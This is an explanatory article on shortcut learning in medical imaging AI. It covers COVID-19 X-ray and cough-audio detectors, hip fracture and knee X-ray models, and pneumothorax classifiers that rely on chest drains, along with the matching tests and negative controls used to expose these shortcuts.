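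Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, based on interviews with DeGrave and Janizek, reports that they audited hundreds of models. They had to build these themselves because research groups mostly published instructions for making their models instead of the trained models. The same instructions can produce somewhat different networks each time, so the audit did not test the exact networks that other groups had reported on.

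### How a shortcut can pass an external test

A classifier can pass an external test by using a cue that still predicts the diagnosis at the new site, as the word "PORTABLE" might. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, men make up 60% of people with COVID-19 and 50% of people without it. A classifier that recognises only the patient's sex will get an AUC of 0.55 at both, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Several such cues can add up, and the external result would not show whether the classifier was using them or signs of disease.

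DeGrave and colleagues checked whether such cues were available to their networks. They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the X-ray's projection (whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front). These networks also performed well on the other dataset. The difference in how patients were positioned was also present in the other dataset, and the shoulder experiment had already shown that the COVID-19 networks responded to it.

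They conclude from this that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They measured that half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, but not how much of the remaining half came from sex, projection and positioning. Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable inference, but less certain than the measured drop. The generated images suggest that the networks could also learn real changes in the lungs.

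### Contrast and sharpness

A developer who knows about side markers can cover them. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied differences in contrast and sharpness, which affect the whole image and vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing software. These differences are much harder to remove because disease also changes contrast and texture on an X-ray. They are also hard for a person to notice as a pattern across thousands of images.

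Their method checks a dataset for the cue before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital at random into two equal groups, altered the sharpness of one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because all the X-rays were normal and the split was random, sharpness was the only consistent difference between the groups that the network could learn. They trained a second kind of network on contrast in the same way, and call both kinds "shortcut detectives".

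The researchers tested each network twice on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where patients with and without the disease came from the same hospitals in the same months. In the first test, the network should find no difference between the two groups, giving an AUC of about 0.5. In the second, the researchers added the cue to one group's X-rays, and the network should separate the groups perfectly. All five network designs they tried passed, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56 on the first test and perfect separation on the second.

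They then applied the detectives to other collections, including COVIDx, a widely used public dataset assembled from several sources. They also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and tested each on other data. All figures below are AUCs, and those for the detectives come from the DenseNet versions.

| Data tested | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Classifier trained on COVIDx | Classifier trained at Henry Ford |
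|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 (internal) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia region, 11 hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC, several American institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

In COVIDx, a network that had not been trained on COVID-19 could separate patients with the disease from those without it by image sharpness alone, with an AUC of 0.84. The classifier trained on COVIDx scored perfectly on its internal test but only slightly better than chance everywhere else. The Henry Ford classifier scored much lower on its internal test but much higher at every other site, so choosing between the two by internal score would have favored the one that generalized worse.

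The results support the explanation that the problem is how patients were recruited, not the region or the number of images. In the Valencian collection that Zhang and colleagues used, patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same group of hospitals between February and April 2020, and neither detective found much. DeGrave and colleagues had paired Valencian cases with older X-rays from a single hospital, and their networks failed to generalize to new data. Contrast and sharpness may not explain all of the COVIDx classifier's drop, because COVIDx may contain many other differences between its sources and a detective finds only the cue it was trained to find.

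*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that three published models, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVIDNet, fared much like the COVIDx classifier. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx test images but did far worse on other data. On X-rays from hospitals in Leeds, they could not separate the kinds of patients a doctor there would need to tell apart. Heatmaps often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches in both lungs that are typical of COVID-19.

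Performance still fell from one population to another in later work. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports AUCs of 0.70 in Leeds and 0.60 on an international dataset. Sensitivity fell from 52% to 26% for CORONET, the model whose performance dropped most.

### What became of the pandemic's imaging models

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described machine learning models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after checking their quality. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

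Roberts and colleagues based that verdict on more than shortcuts. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, a later literature review, reports that they also objected to datasets that were too small and to insufficient validation. These problems can make a model useless in the clinic even if its positive and negative cases came from the same ward.

The faulty classifiers probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use of such models was likely rare or nonexistent. Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with PCR laboratory tests, and hospitals are wary of liability. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

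### Coughs, speech and two ways of recruiting volunteers

Collecting patients with and without a disease in the same place and at the same time removes the differences between sources, but not those between the patients themselves. People with COVID-19 may be older or more severely ill than the others, and a classifier could use these differences at Henry Ford and at every external hospital. A large British study of sound recordings shows how much performance such differences can account for.

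During the pandemic, many groups tried to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or a voice, since a test that needed only a smartphone would have been cheap and fast. By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers on the idea, 44 of which reported an AUC or a similar score above 0.90. Researchers working on the UK government's pandemic response collected recordings from 67,842 adults in England with known PCR results, 23,514 of them positive. The volunteers read out a sentence, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once and then coughed three times. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance.

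The researchers recruited participants between March 2021 and March 2022 through REACT, a survey that sent tests to a random sample of people on the health service's patient register, whether or not they felt ill, and through Test and Trace, the national testing service. The great majority of people tested by Test and Trace had come forward because they had symptoms. REACT contributed a higher proportion of people without COVID-19. Healthcare in Europe's *Study shows lack of reliability* quotes one of the researchers as saying that almost everyone with COVID-19 in the dataset had some symptoms, so the model learned to treat audible symptoms as a proxy for infection and overdiagnosed the disease.

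COVID-19 does cause coughs, so part of this link is real. Recruitment makes it much stronger. Take a population in which 2% of people are infected, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the rest, which are the figures the UK researchers used as an illustration. Having symptoms then multiplies the odds of infection by about 7. Now suppose that a study recruits 1,000 people from this population at random and another 1,000 from a testing service that sees only people with symptoms, half of whom are infected:

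| Recruitment route | Infected, with symptoms | Infected, without symptoms | Not infected, with symptoms | Not infected, without symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey | 13 | 7 | 196 | 784 |
| Testing service | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Both | 513 | 7 | 696 | 784 |

Among the 2,000 volunteers, the odds of infection are about 83 times as high for people with symptoms as for people without them. The stronger link comes from combining a recruitment route that supplies most of the infected people with one that supplies most of the healthy people, not from a change in the disease. Within the testing service, symptoms don't help identify who is infected, because everyone has them. Recruiting this way would also link infection to symptoms unrelated to COVID-19, as long as they prompt people to get tested. In the real study, the correlation between having symptoms and having COVID-19 was 0.66,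 compared with 0.15 in the illustrative population.

The fault is milder than in the X-ray datasets because both recruitment routes included people with and without COVID-19. Researchers could therefore measure how much the link between route and diagnosis had contributed to the detectors' accuracy.

### What remained after matching

When the researchers split the volunteers into training and test groups at random, as earlier studies had done, their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 from the spoken sentence. They then built a matched test set by grouping people who shared a recruitment route, a ten-year age band, a sex and the same answers to six questions about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom. From each group they drew equal numbers of people with and without COVID-19, 907 of each in total. A classifier that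 relied only on the matched characteristics would have an AUC of 0.5 on this set.

The classifier's AUC fell to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). Training it on matched data as well raised the AUC only to 0.635, so the weak result was not simply because the classifier had learned to rely on symptoms.

Two other tests would have missed the problem. One used certain groups of people, defined by characteristics such as region, ethnicity or first language, only in the test data. The other used only volunteers who joined after 29 November 2021. Developers often regard such splits between training and test data as demanding, but both tests gave inflated scores because the new volunteers had come through the same recruitment routes. On matched volunteers from the later period, the AUC was 0.621. DeGrave and colleagues had warned of the same problem with external X-ray tests, and this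 study measured the inflation.

The researchers explored why the AUC of 0.62 was still above chance. COVID-19 might leave a faint trace in the voice, but the volunteers might also have had unreported symptoms or made their recordings in different surroundings. In one exploratory analysis, the researchers took the acoustic measurements used by a simpler model and replaced those of each infected person with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should have removed any signal specific to COVID-19. The simpler model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55 rather than to 0.5, which suggests that some of the remaining signal came from unrecorded confounders. The researchers regard these analyses as inconclusive.

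### Comparison with a list of symptoms

Matching shows whether a recording contains information about infection beyond the matched facts. To test whether audio would also be more useful to a health service than asking people about their symptoms, the researchers assembled a test set that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. On this set, the audio classifier reached an AUC of 0.733. A simple model that used only reported symptoms and personal details such as age and sex reached 0.757, and a model that combined these with the audio reached 0.787.

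With those proportions, asking only whether a person has any symptoms gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.65 − 0.20)/2, or 0.725. The audio classifier, trained on tens of thousands of recordings, scored only slightly higher.

The order was the same on an independent set of recordings from another group. A symptom model reached 0.81, the UK classifier 0.68 and that group's own audio classifier 0.66. The test set had only 200 recordings, so the difference between the two audio classifiers could be due to chance.

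Adding audio to the symptom model produced a statistically significant gain. To judge whether it mattered, the researchers estimated how many infections each model would prevent if people who tested positive isolated, then subtracted a penalty for the isolation. Which model did better depended on how common the disease was, how fast it was spreading and how large the penalty was. The researchers allow that audio could still help where people have a reason to misreport their symptoms, or where monitoring has to work without asking them anything.

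## Hip fractures and the routines of a single hospital

A classifier can come to rely on collection variables even if all its images come from one hospital system, because staff don't handle every patient the same way. They mark some X-ray orders as urgent and use different machines in different departments, as Zech and colleagues found with portable chest X-rays at Mount Sinai. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much such routines contributed to a hip fracture classifier's predictions. A reliable classifier would be useful because radiologists miss fractures more often than anything else on pelvic X-rays.

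The dataset contained 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 machines. A program labeled about 3% of the X-rays as showing a fracture, based on the radiologists' reports. Each X-ray also came with five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process variables, including the scanner, the department, the date, the priority of the order and the waiting time.

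The researchers shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained only on everyday photographs, which turned it into 2,048 numbers. They then compressed these to ten and fitted a logistic regression to predict fracture. The compression keeps whatever varies most between images, which here was the scanner, the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The design therefore favoured the shortcut, because a thin fracture line could easily disappear in this process.

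### What the image revealed, and what the records added

The same ten numbers predicted all 19 recorded variables better than chance. They separated the two most common scanner models perfectly (AUC 1.00), the two most common manufacturers almost perfectly (0.98), and urgent from routine orders fairly well (0.79). *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, misreports the scanner-model result as showing that the scanner predicts hip fracture perfectly. Fifteen of the 19 variables were associated with fracture, but none perfectly.

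Badgeley and colleagues then compared models that had access to different information:

| Information used | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 |
| Process variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 |
| Patient and process variables | 0.87 |
| Image, patient and process variables | 0.91 |

A model given only process variables, which describe how the hospital handled the X-ray, predicted fracture much better than the model given the image. Adding the image to the process variables did not detectably improve the prediction. An urgent order often means that someone has already examined the patient and suspects a break, so the process variables reflect some of the staff's judgement.

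### Matching patients step by step

To find out whether the image model was detecting fractures or patient and process variables, the researchers built several test sets from the same 207 X-rays with fractures, pairing each with one X-ray without a fracture. In the first set, they picked the fracture-free X-ray at random. In the others, they picked the most similar one still available, judged by age and sex in one set, all five patient variables in the next, and the patient and process variables together in the last. The British study of cough recordings used matching for the same purpose.

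The false alarms below come from Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), the preprint of the same title.

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC | False alarms | Patients in the set | Scanners in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 49 of 209 | 275 | 10 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 | 68 of 198 | 252 | 9 |
| Similar patient variables | 0.67 | 95 of 209 | 217 | 8 |
| Similar patient and process variables | 0.52 | 128 of 204 | 186 | 6 |

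The model detected about three-quarters of the fractures in every set, as expected, since the fracture images never changed. The AUC fell because the model gave higher scores to the new comparison patients, who had no fracture but resembled fracture patients in age, symptoms and how the hospital had dealt with them. In the last set, the model wrongly flagged 63% of them.

Balancing age and sex alone made almost no difference. Many public image collections record little else about the patient, so a developer testing on one of them could wrongly conclude that the model was detecting fractures from the bone itself. Adding pain, falls and body mass index to the matching also evened out the fracture rate between the two most common scanners. Badgeley and colleagues take this as a sign that staff sent patients with different symptoms to different machines.

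### What an AUC of 0.52 means

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fracture indirectly, through variables associated with it. The last test set supports this. Among patients with similar records, the score was almost useless for identifying who had a fracture, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58 is compatible with only a weak signal. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the 411 images as independent although they come from only 186 patients.

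The last step added all the process variables at once, so the scanner, any other process variable, or several together could account for the drop in AUC from 0.67 to 0.52. Matching on process variables first might also have divided the loss differently, so we can't conclude that patient variables explain 0.10 of the AUC and process variables 0.15.

Matching discards most of the healthy patients and keeps an unusual group, so the matched result doesn't estimate how the model would do in ordinary use at Mount Sinai. The average age in the last matched set was 74, compared with 61 in the full test data, and the share of X-rays that followed a recent fall was twice as high. On the ordinary mix of patients the AUC was 0.78, and it would probably stay near that as long as the hospital kept its routines.

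Matching can also remove real evidence, which is a harder problem. Thin bones show on an X-ray and are a good reason to suspect a fracture, but patients of the same age, sex and weight tend to have similar bones, so the comparison hides much of this evidence. A bad hip fracture also often leaves the leg turned outwards and leads to an urgent order. If the comparison patients all have urgent orders too, more of them will be badly hurt and lying awkwardly, so the position of the leg will be less useful for identifying a fracture, even though the break caused it in the fracture patients. The AUC of 0.52 therefore shows that the model added little to the recorded variables, not that everything it used was irrelevant to the fracture.

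A model that detects the fracture itself should perform about as well after matching, and a hip fracture classifier from the University of Adelaide did. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on it, its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched sets. Its developers had used only emergency patients, 12% of whom had fractures, and about twice as many training images as Badgeley and colleagues. They had also trained a separate network to find the hip joint and crop the image to it, which removed the edges and kept the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so this was an easier test, but an AUC of 0.99 leaves little for a confounder to explain.

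The Mount Sinai model was trained on only 572 X-rays with fractures, at low resolution. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that this shortage of positive examples may have made it rely more on the recorded variables. *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection* also suggests that confounders matter most where the disease is hard to see. Its regression tested whether a network's output helped predict fracture once age and sex were known. The output clearly helped on an ordinary test set, but its contribution was no longer detectable on a set of hard cases (p = 0.43), which doesn't prove that there was none.

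### Counting the same evidence twice

If a classifier works alone, it may not matter that part of its score comes from the patient's age or the urgency of the order, as long as these stay linked to fractures. But a doctor who already knows these things and also uses the score may count them twice.

Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture and that an urgent order multiplies the odds by 5. A doctor who knows the order was urgent should estimate about a 13% chance of a fracture before seeing the classifier's score. If the score is high and she treats it as new evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 again, her estimate rises to about 44%. But if the score was high only because the image came from the scanner used for urgent cases, she has counted the urgency twice, and the chance is still about 13%. The same mistake can lead her to underestimate the risk for a patient with a routine order.

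Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a Naive Bayes model, which multiplies the odds by each piece of evidence in turn, as though the pieces were independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Combining the image score with the patient variables this way gave an AUC of 0.84. A model fitted to both together, which could learn how they overlap, gave 0.86. With the process variables included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91.

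These losses are small, but the AUC would not change if every doctor squared the evidence for every patient, no matter how wrong the probabilities became. The simulation also did not include radiologists, who might give the score more or less weight than the formula does.

The naive combination still outperformed the patient and process variables alone, 0.90 to 0.87, which does not fit easily with the result of the matched test. The image score must have contained information that the simple model of those variables lacked. That information could be a little real evidence of fracture. It could also be details about the patient and process that were missing from the records, since the department was not recorded for about a third of the X-rays and may have been detectable from the image.

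Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the recorded variables to the model explicitly, so that its output shows how much of the estimated risk comes from the image and how much from everything else. A doctor could then adjust the second part. For example, if the model had raised its estimate of a woman's risk because she was past menopause, her doctor could account for her hormone replacement therapy.

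### Asking a network for something a knee cannot show

Matching works only for variables that somebody recorded, but a negative control can be run without a list of such variables. The researcher trains a network to predict something that the image cannot plausibly show. If the network succeeds, it must be relying on something else in the image that is correlated with the target.

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of images at over 25,000. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

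The researchers traced part of this to the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the site where the patient was examined, and people at different sites may well eat differently. The researchers also showed that a network could predict the year an X-ray was taken. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that removing these cues helped only a little, because the network then began using others.

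Some of the network's success may have come from the knees themselves. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger bones, so a network that recognised men could predict beer drinking better than chance without detecting anything about the scanner. The control shows that the network can make the prediction indirectly, but not whether it uses traces of the equipment or features of the patient.

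If a network can reach an AUC of 0.73 for beer, then an AUC of about 0.7 for a newly claimed link between knee X-rays and another condition is weak evidence that the knee shows that condition. A plausible heatmap doesn't add much, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 commentary, points out that the bean predictions came with saliency maps too. The researchers warn that a network trained for another task, such as diagnosing arthritis, would not necessarily use these cues.

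### Other controls, and what they catch

A nonsense prediction can also succeed because of a fault in the test. Jungo and Hewer (2023), in *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, used two commercial platforms that train image classifiers without programming. They trained classifiers to predict whether pictures of one type of brain tumour came from cases with odd or even laboratory numbers. The platforms reported accuracies of 78% and 81%. On cases that had supplied no training images, average accuracy across the odd and even groups was roughly chance. One platform correctly identified 82% of the odd cases and 34% of the even ones, and the other identified 88% and 6%.

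The platforms' own tests used new pictures of patients already in the training data, so recognising the patient was enough. When Jungo and Hewer put half of each patient's pictures in each group, so that recognising the patient was no longer enough, the reported accuracy fell to about 45%. A negative control should therefore use separate patients for training and testing before anyone attributes the accuracy to the scanner.

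In *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* (September 2026), Na and Ahn applied several simple controls to a public set of knee X-rays from 186 patients at one trauma centre. They first shuffled the diagnoses at random. The network memorised the shuffled labels almost perfectly in training but scored at chance on other patients, so the test had no data leak. Shuffling cannot expose a shortcut, however, because it breaks every link the diagnosis has, including its link to the scanner.

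As a second control, Na and Ahn fitted a simple model to facts such as the patient's age, the size of the images, and whether the file included a CT scan, without giving it the pixels. In distinguishing patients with a fracture at the top of the shinbone from those without one, this model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the proportions of each group classified correctly) of 0.814. The network's was 0.833, a difference that could be due to chance.

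Doctors had ordered CT scans when they suspected this fracture, so 126 of the 128 patients with it had a scan, compared with 24 of the 58 others. The network was not given this information, so its similar score doesn't prove that it relied on the same information. But the similarity does mean that a score of 0.833 is not evidence that the network can detect the fracture from the bone itself.

Na and Ahn then took only the 128 patients with the fracture, nearly all of whom had a CT scan, and had the models classify it as one of six types. The model without pixels fell to 0.177, close to the 0.167 expected by chance, while the network scored 0.345. The network still scored 0.257 when they blacked out the shinbone. The blacked-out area still showed the outline an expert had drawn around the bone, and a simple model using only this outline scored 0.213.

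## Collapsed lungs and the drains used to treat them

Na and Ahn's knee patients had CT scans because doctors already suspected a fracture. In patients with a collapsed lung, the X-ray itself often shows the treatment. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can follow an injury or a medical procedure, or happen with no obvious cause, and some forms are fatal without treatment. Doctors may just monitor a small one. For others, they insert a tube called a chest drain between the ribs to let the air out. On an X-ray, the drain is often easier to see than the edge of the collapsed lung.

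A patient may have one X-ray before the drain goes in and several afterwards, as staff check the drain's position and whether the lung has re-expanded. Treated patients can therefore make up most of the positive images in a hospital's archive. The label "pneumothorax" is correct as long as some air remains around the lung, but hospitals mainly need a classifier for patients nobody has diagnosed yet. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, wanted to move such patients up the radiologist's queue. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that a Munich hospital took an hour and a half on average to report on X-rays with a pneumothorax, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one.

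### An average over treated and untreated patients

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) showed how treated patients can inflate a classifier's score in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a diagnosis contains unlabelled subgroups, so a classifier can do badly on one of them without this showing in its overall score.

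They tested a copy of CheXNet that Zech had trained on the NIH collection (ChestX-ray14), which doesn't record drains. While looking through the classifier's mistakes, the team's radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set as having a drain or not.

| Pneumothorax images tested | AUC | Share missed if the classifier flags half of the images without pneumothorax |
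|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 6% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 1% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 15% |

The classifier almost never missed treated patients, who had little to gain from it, and its misses were concentrated among untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk. A developer who checked only the overall AUC would have been satisfied, because at 0.87 it closely matched the published figure for this kind of classifier.

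If both groups of positive images are ranked against the same negative ones, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

overall AUC = d × (AUC with drains) + (1 − d) × (AUC without drains)

Here d is the share of positive images with a drain. With the figures above, the same classifier would have an AUC of 0.93 on an archive where 95% of positive images had drains and 0.77 on one where none did.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put d at 80%, which would give an AUC of 0.91 instead of the 0.87 they report. In the hand-made labels used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), 1,692 of the 2,665 positive test images, or 63%, have drains. That share fits both the AUCs and the missed cases much better than 80% does.

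Errors in the pneumothorax labels are a bigger problem for interpreting the result. In Oakden-Rayner's earlier review of the collection, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), only 60% of the images labelled as pneumothorax and lacking a drain appeared to show a pneumothorax. If the classifier ranked the other 40% no higher than ordinary negative images, its AUC for the real untreated cases would be (0.77 − 0.4 × 0.5)/0.6, or 0.95, leaving no gap to explain. This is an extreme assumption, since wrongly labelled patients may well have other lung problems that raise their scores. If the classifier ranked them above 70% of the negatives on average, the corrected AUC would be 0.82. Untreated pneumothoraces may also be smaller and harder to see. The NIH result alone therefore can't establish how much the classifier relied on drains.

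### Separating the drain from the disease

The Munich study provides better evidence because people checked the images themselves and recorded drains in patients with and without pneumothorax. In that study, Rueckel and colleagues tested several classifiers on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Drains were present in 507 of the 677 images with a pneumothorax on one side (75%) and in 293 of the 2,302 without one (13%).

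Ranking these images only by whether they contain a drain would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.13)/2, or 0.81. The established classifiers trained on public data, including CheXNet, reached at most 0.778. In terms of the log-odds formula, the presence of a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by about 6, and its absence divides them by about 3.5. Patients still waiting for a diagnosis have no drain yet, so this reduction applies to all of them.

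The table compares two more classifiers with how well the presence of a drain alone would predict a pneumothorax. Algorithm 1 was trained on NIH images. Algorithm 2 was trained on fewer images, some from other hospitals, and experts had verified an outline of the pneumothorax in every positive image.

| Images with pneumothorax, ranked against all images without it | AUC from the drain alone | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
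|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.44 | 0.601 | 0.831 |

Rueckel and colleagues also tested Algorithm 1 on only two groups, untreated patients with pneumothorax and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. It could not tell them apart at all, even when the gap between lung and chest wall was more than 2 cm wide, so small or mislabelled cases can't readily explain the failure. This result is much stronger evidence of reliance on drains than a lower score for untreated patients.

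The gap between treated and untreated cases shrank from 0.17 for Algorithm 1 to 0.06 for Algorithm 2. Rueckel and colleagues, some of whom worked for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, credit the outlines, which mark the evidence in the training images. The new hospitals may also have helped, since the study introduced both at once. Some of the gap remained for pneumothoraces narrower than 1 cm, perhaps because many were too small to outline and so were missing from the training data.

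### Why another hospital's archive does not expose the problem

The earlier classifiers used cues specific to particular hospitals or ways of recruiting patients. Drains are found with pneumothorax in nearly every hospital because they are a standard treatment, so a classifier that relies on them can do well on another hospital's archive, much as a COVID-19 detector can pass an external test by using a cue that is also present in the test data.

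*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) compares classifiers on NIH and Stanford images with and without drains, and Pedersen and colleagues report the same pattern in both datasets. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces without drains and notably better as the share with drains rose. The AUC of such a classifier on an external archive therefore depends partly on how many treated patients that archive contains.

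The classifier can face a shift from treated to untreated patients on its first day of use, even at the hospital that supplied the training data. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it has to rank patients by other features it has learned, and a threshold chosen on archived images will miss more of the patients with pneumothorax. To estimate its performance there, a tester should remove images of patients with drains from both the positives and the negatives. Removing them only from the positives, as in the NIH comparison, can make the AUC misleadingly low, because a classifier that relies on drains will tend to rank negatives with a drain above untreated patients with pneumothorax.

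### Looking for subgroups nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such subgroups. One is to list the subtypes of a condition in advance and label the test images accordingly. When the researchers did this for the Adelaide hip fracture classifier, which had held up well in matched tests, it detected 98% of 643 fractures overall but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. The method works only for subtypes that somebody thought to list, and a list of kinds of pneumothorax might easily omit "already treated". Developers must also use the labels they have. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point to a well-known skin cancer study that had more than 2,000 diagnostic labels for its images but published results only for broad categories.

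Inspecting errors does not require such a list, and it is how the radiologist noticed the drains. But someone has to recognise a pattern among the mistakes, which is difficult if the subgroup is rare or the feature is hard to see.

Clustering automates part of the search. For each image with the condition, the researchers took the numbers the network computes just before its final output, used them to sort the images into groups, and looked for groups with very different error rates. In the NIH images, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error group and 84% of a low-error group. A person still had to look at the images to work out what distinguished the groups.

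The same method failed on a collection of limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. The classifier's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. The researchers could measure this difference because a radiologist had labelled the subtypes. But worn joints made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, so clustering would hardly have drawn attention to them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that clustering has a more general limitation, because training pushes networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, and images that differ in such ways may not form separate groups in the network's features.

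Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, improved the clustering by first training an extra layer to keep the information most relevant to the prediction. Their method recovered the drain cue and suggested a new one for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. Among images without atelectasis, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of those sampled from the classifier's worst-performing group and 10% of those sampled from its best-performing group.

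Drains also helped explain why the classifier performed differently for men and women. In a labelled sample from Stanford, 23% of men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 15% of women. The classifier's AUC differed significantly between the sexes on the ordinary test set, but Olesen and colleagues could no longer detect a difference after equalising the shares of men and women with drains. Developers who saw only the results by sex might have looked for an anatomical cause.

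### Labelling the drains

Because the large public collections didn't record drains, researchers had to add the labels. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned what drains looked like and labelled Stanford images until they had 300 positive images with a drain. In a later project, NEATX, non-experts labelled 3,709 NIH images showing pneumothorax.

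Other researchers trained networks to label X-rays for drains. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a drain detector trained on Boston X-rays whose radiology reports contained terms such as "chest tube". When the researchers applied it to the NIH images, their results closely reproduced those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

Such detectors can be unreliable on patients without pneumothorax, whom NEATX does not include. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a NEATX-trained detector that was 97.1% accurate on held-out NEATX images, but these all came from patients with pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues used another NEATX-trained detector to label the negative images. They examined five images in detail and found drains in three that the detector had labelled as having none. The detector also labelled 46% of the negative test images as having drains, which is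 implausibly high compared with the 13% in Munich, where the patients were probably sicker.

Poor drain labels limit attempts to remove the cue as well as to measure it. The training experiments in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used only the Stanford images on which the researchers' drain detector was most confident. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on a balanced test set of 60 images.

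### Foundation models and a commercial product

The drain effect also appears in foundation models. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained to match medical images with text. Each model diagnosed pneumothorax by comparing an X-ray with short phrases for "pneumothorax" and "no findings", without further training. Five of the six scored higher when the positive images contained drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a prevalence-adjusted measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another collection, so its lack of a drain effect is weak evidence of robustness.

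Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they fitted a simple classifier to the image features of one of these models, MedCLIP. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. They divided the negative images by drain as well, so each AUC appears to compare patients with the same drain status. A classifier could add a fixed amount to the score whenever it detected a drain without changing either AUC, so the small gap is compatible with heavy reliance on drains. The unreliable labels make the gap even harder to interpret.

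A classifier can still detect pneumothorax well without drains as a cue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drain and marked the location of each pneumothorax. Both of its systems reached AUCs above 0.94 on X-rays of patients lying down, which are harder to read than those of patients standing up.

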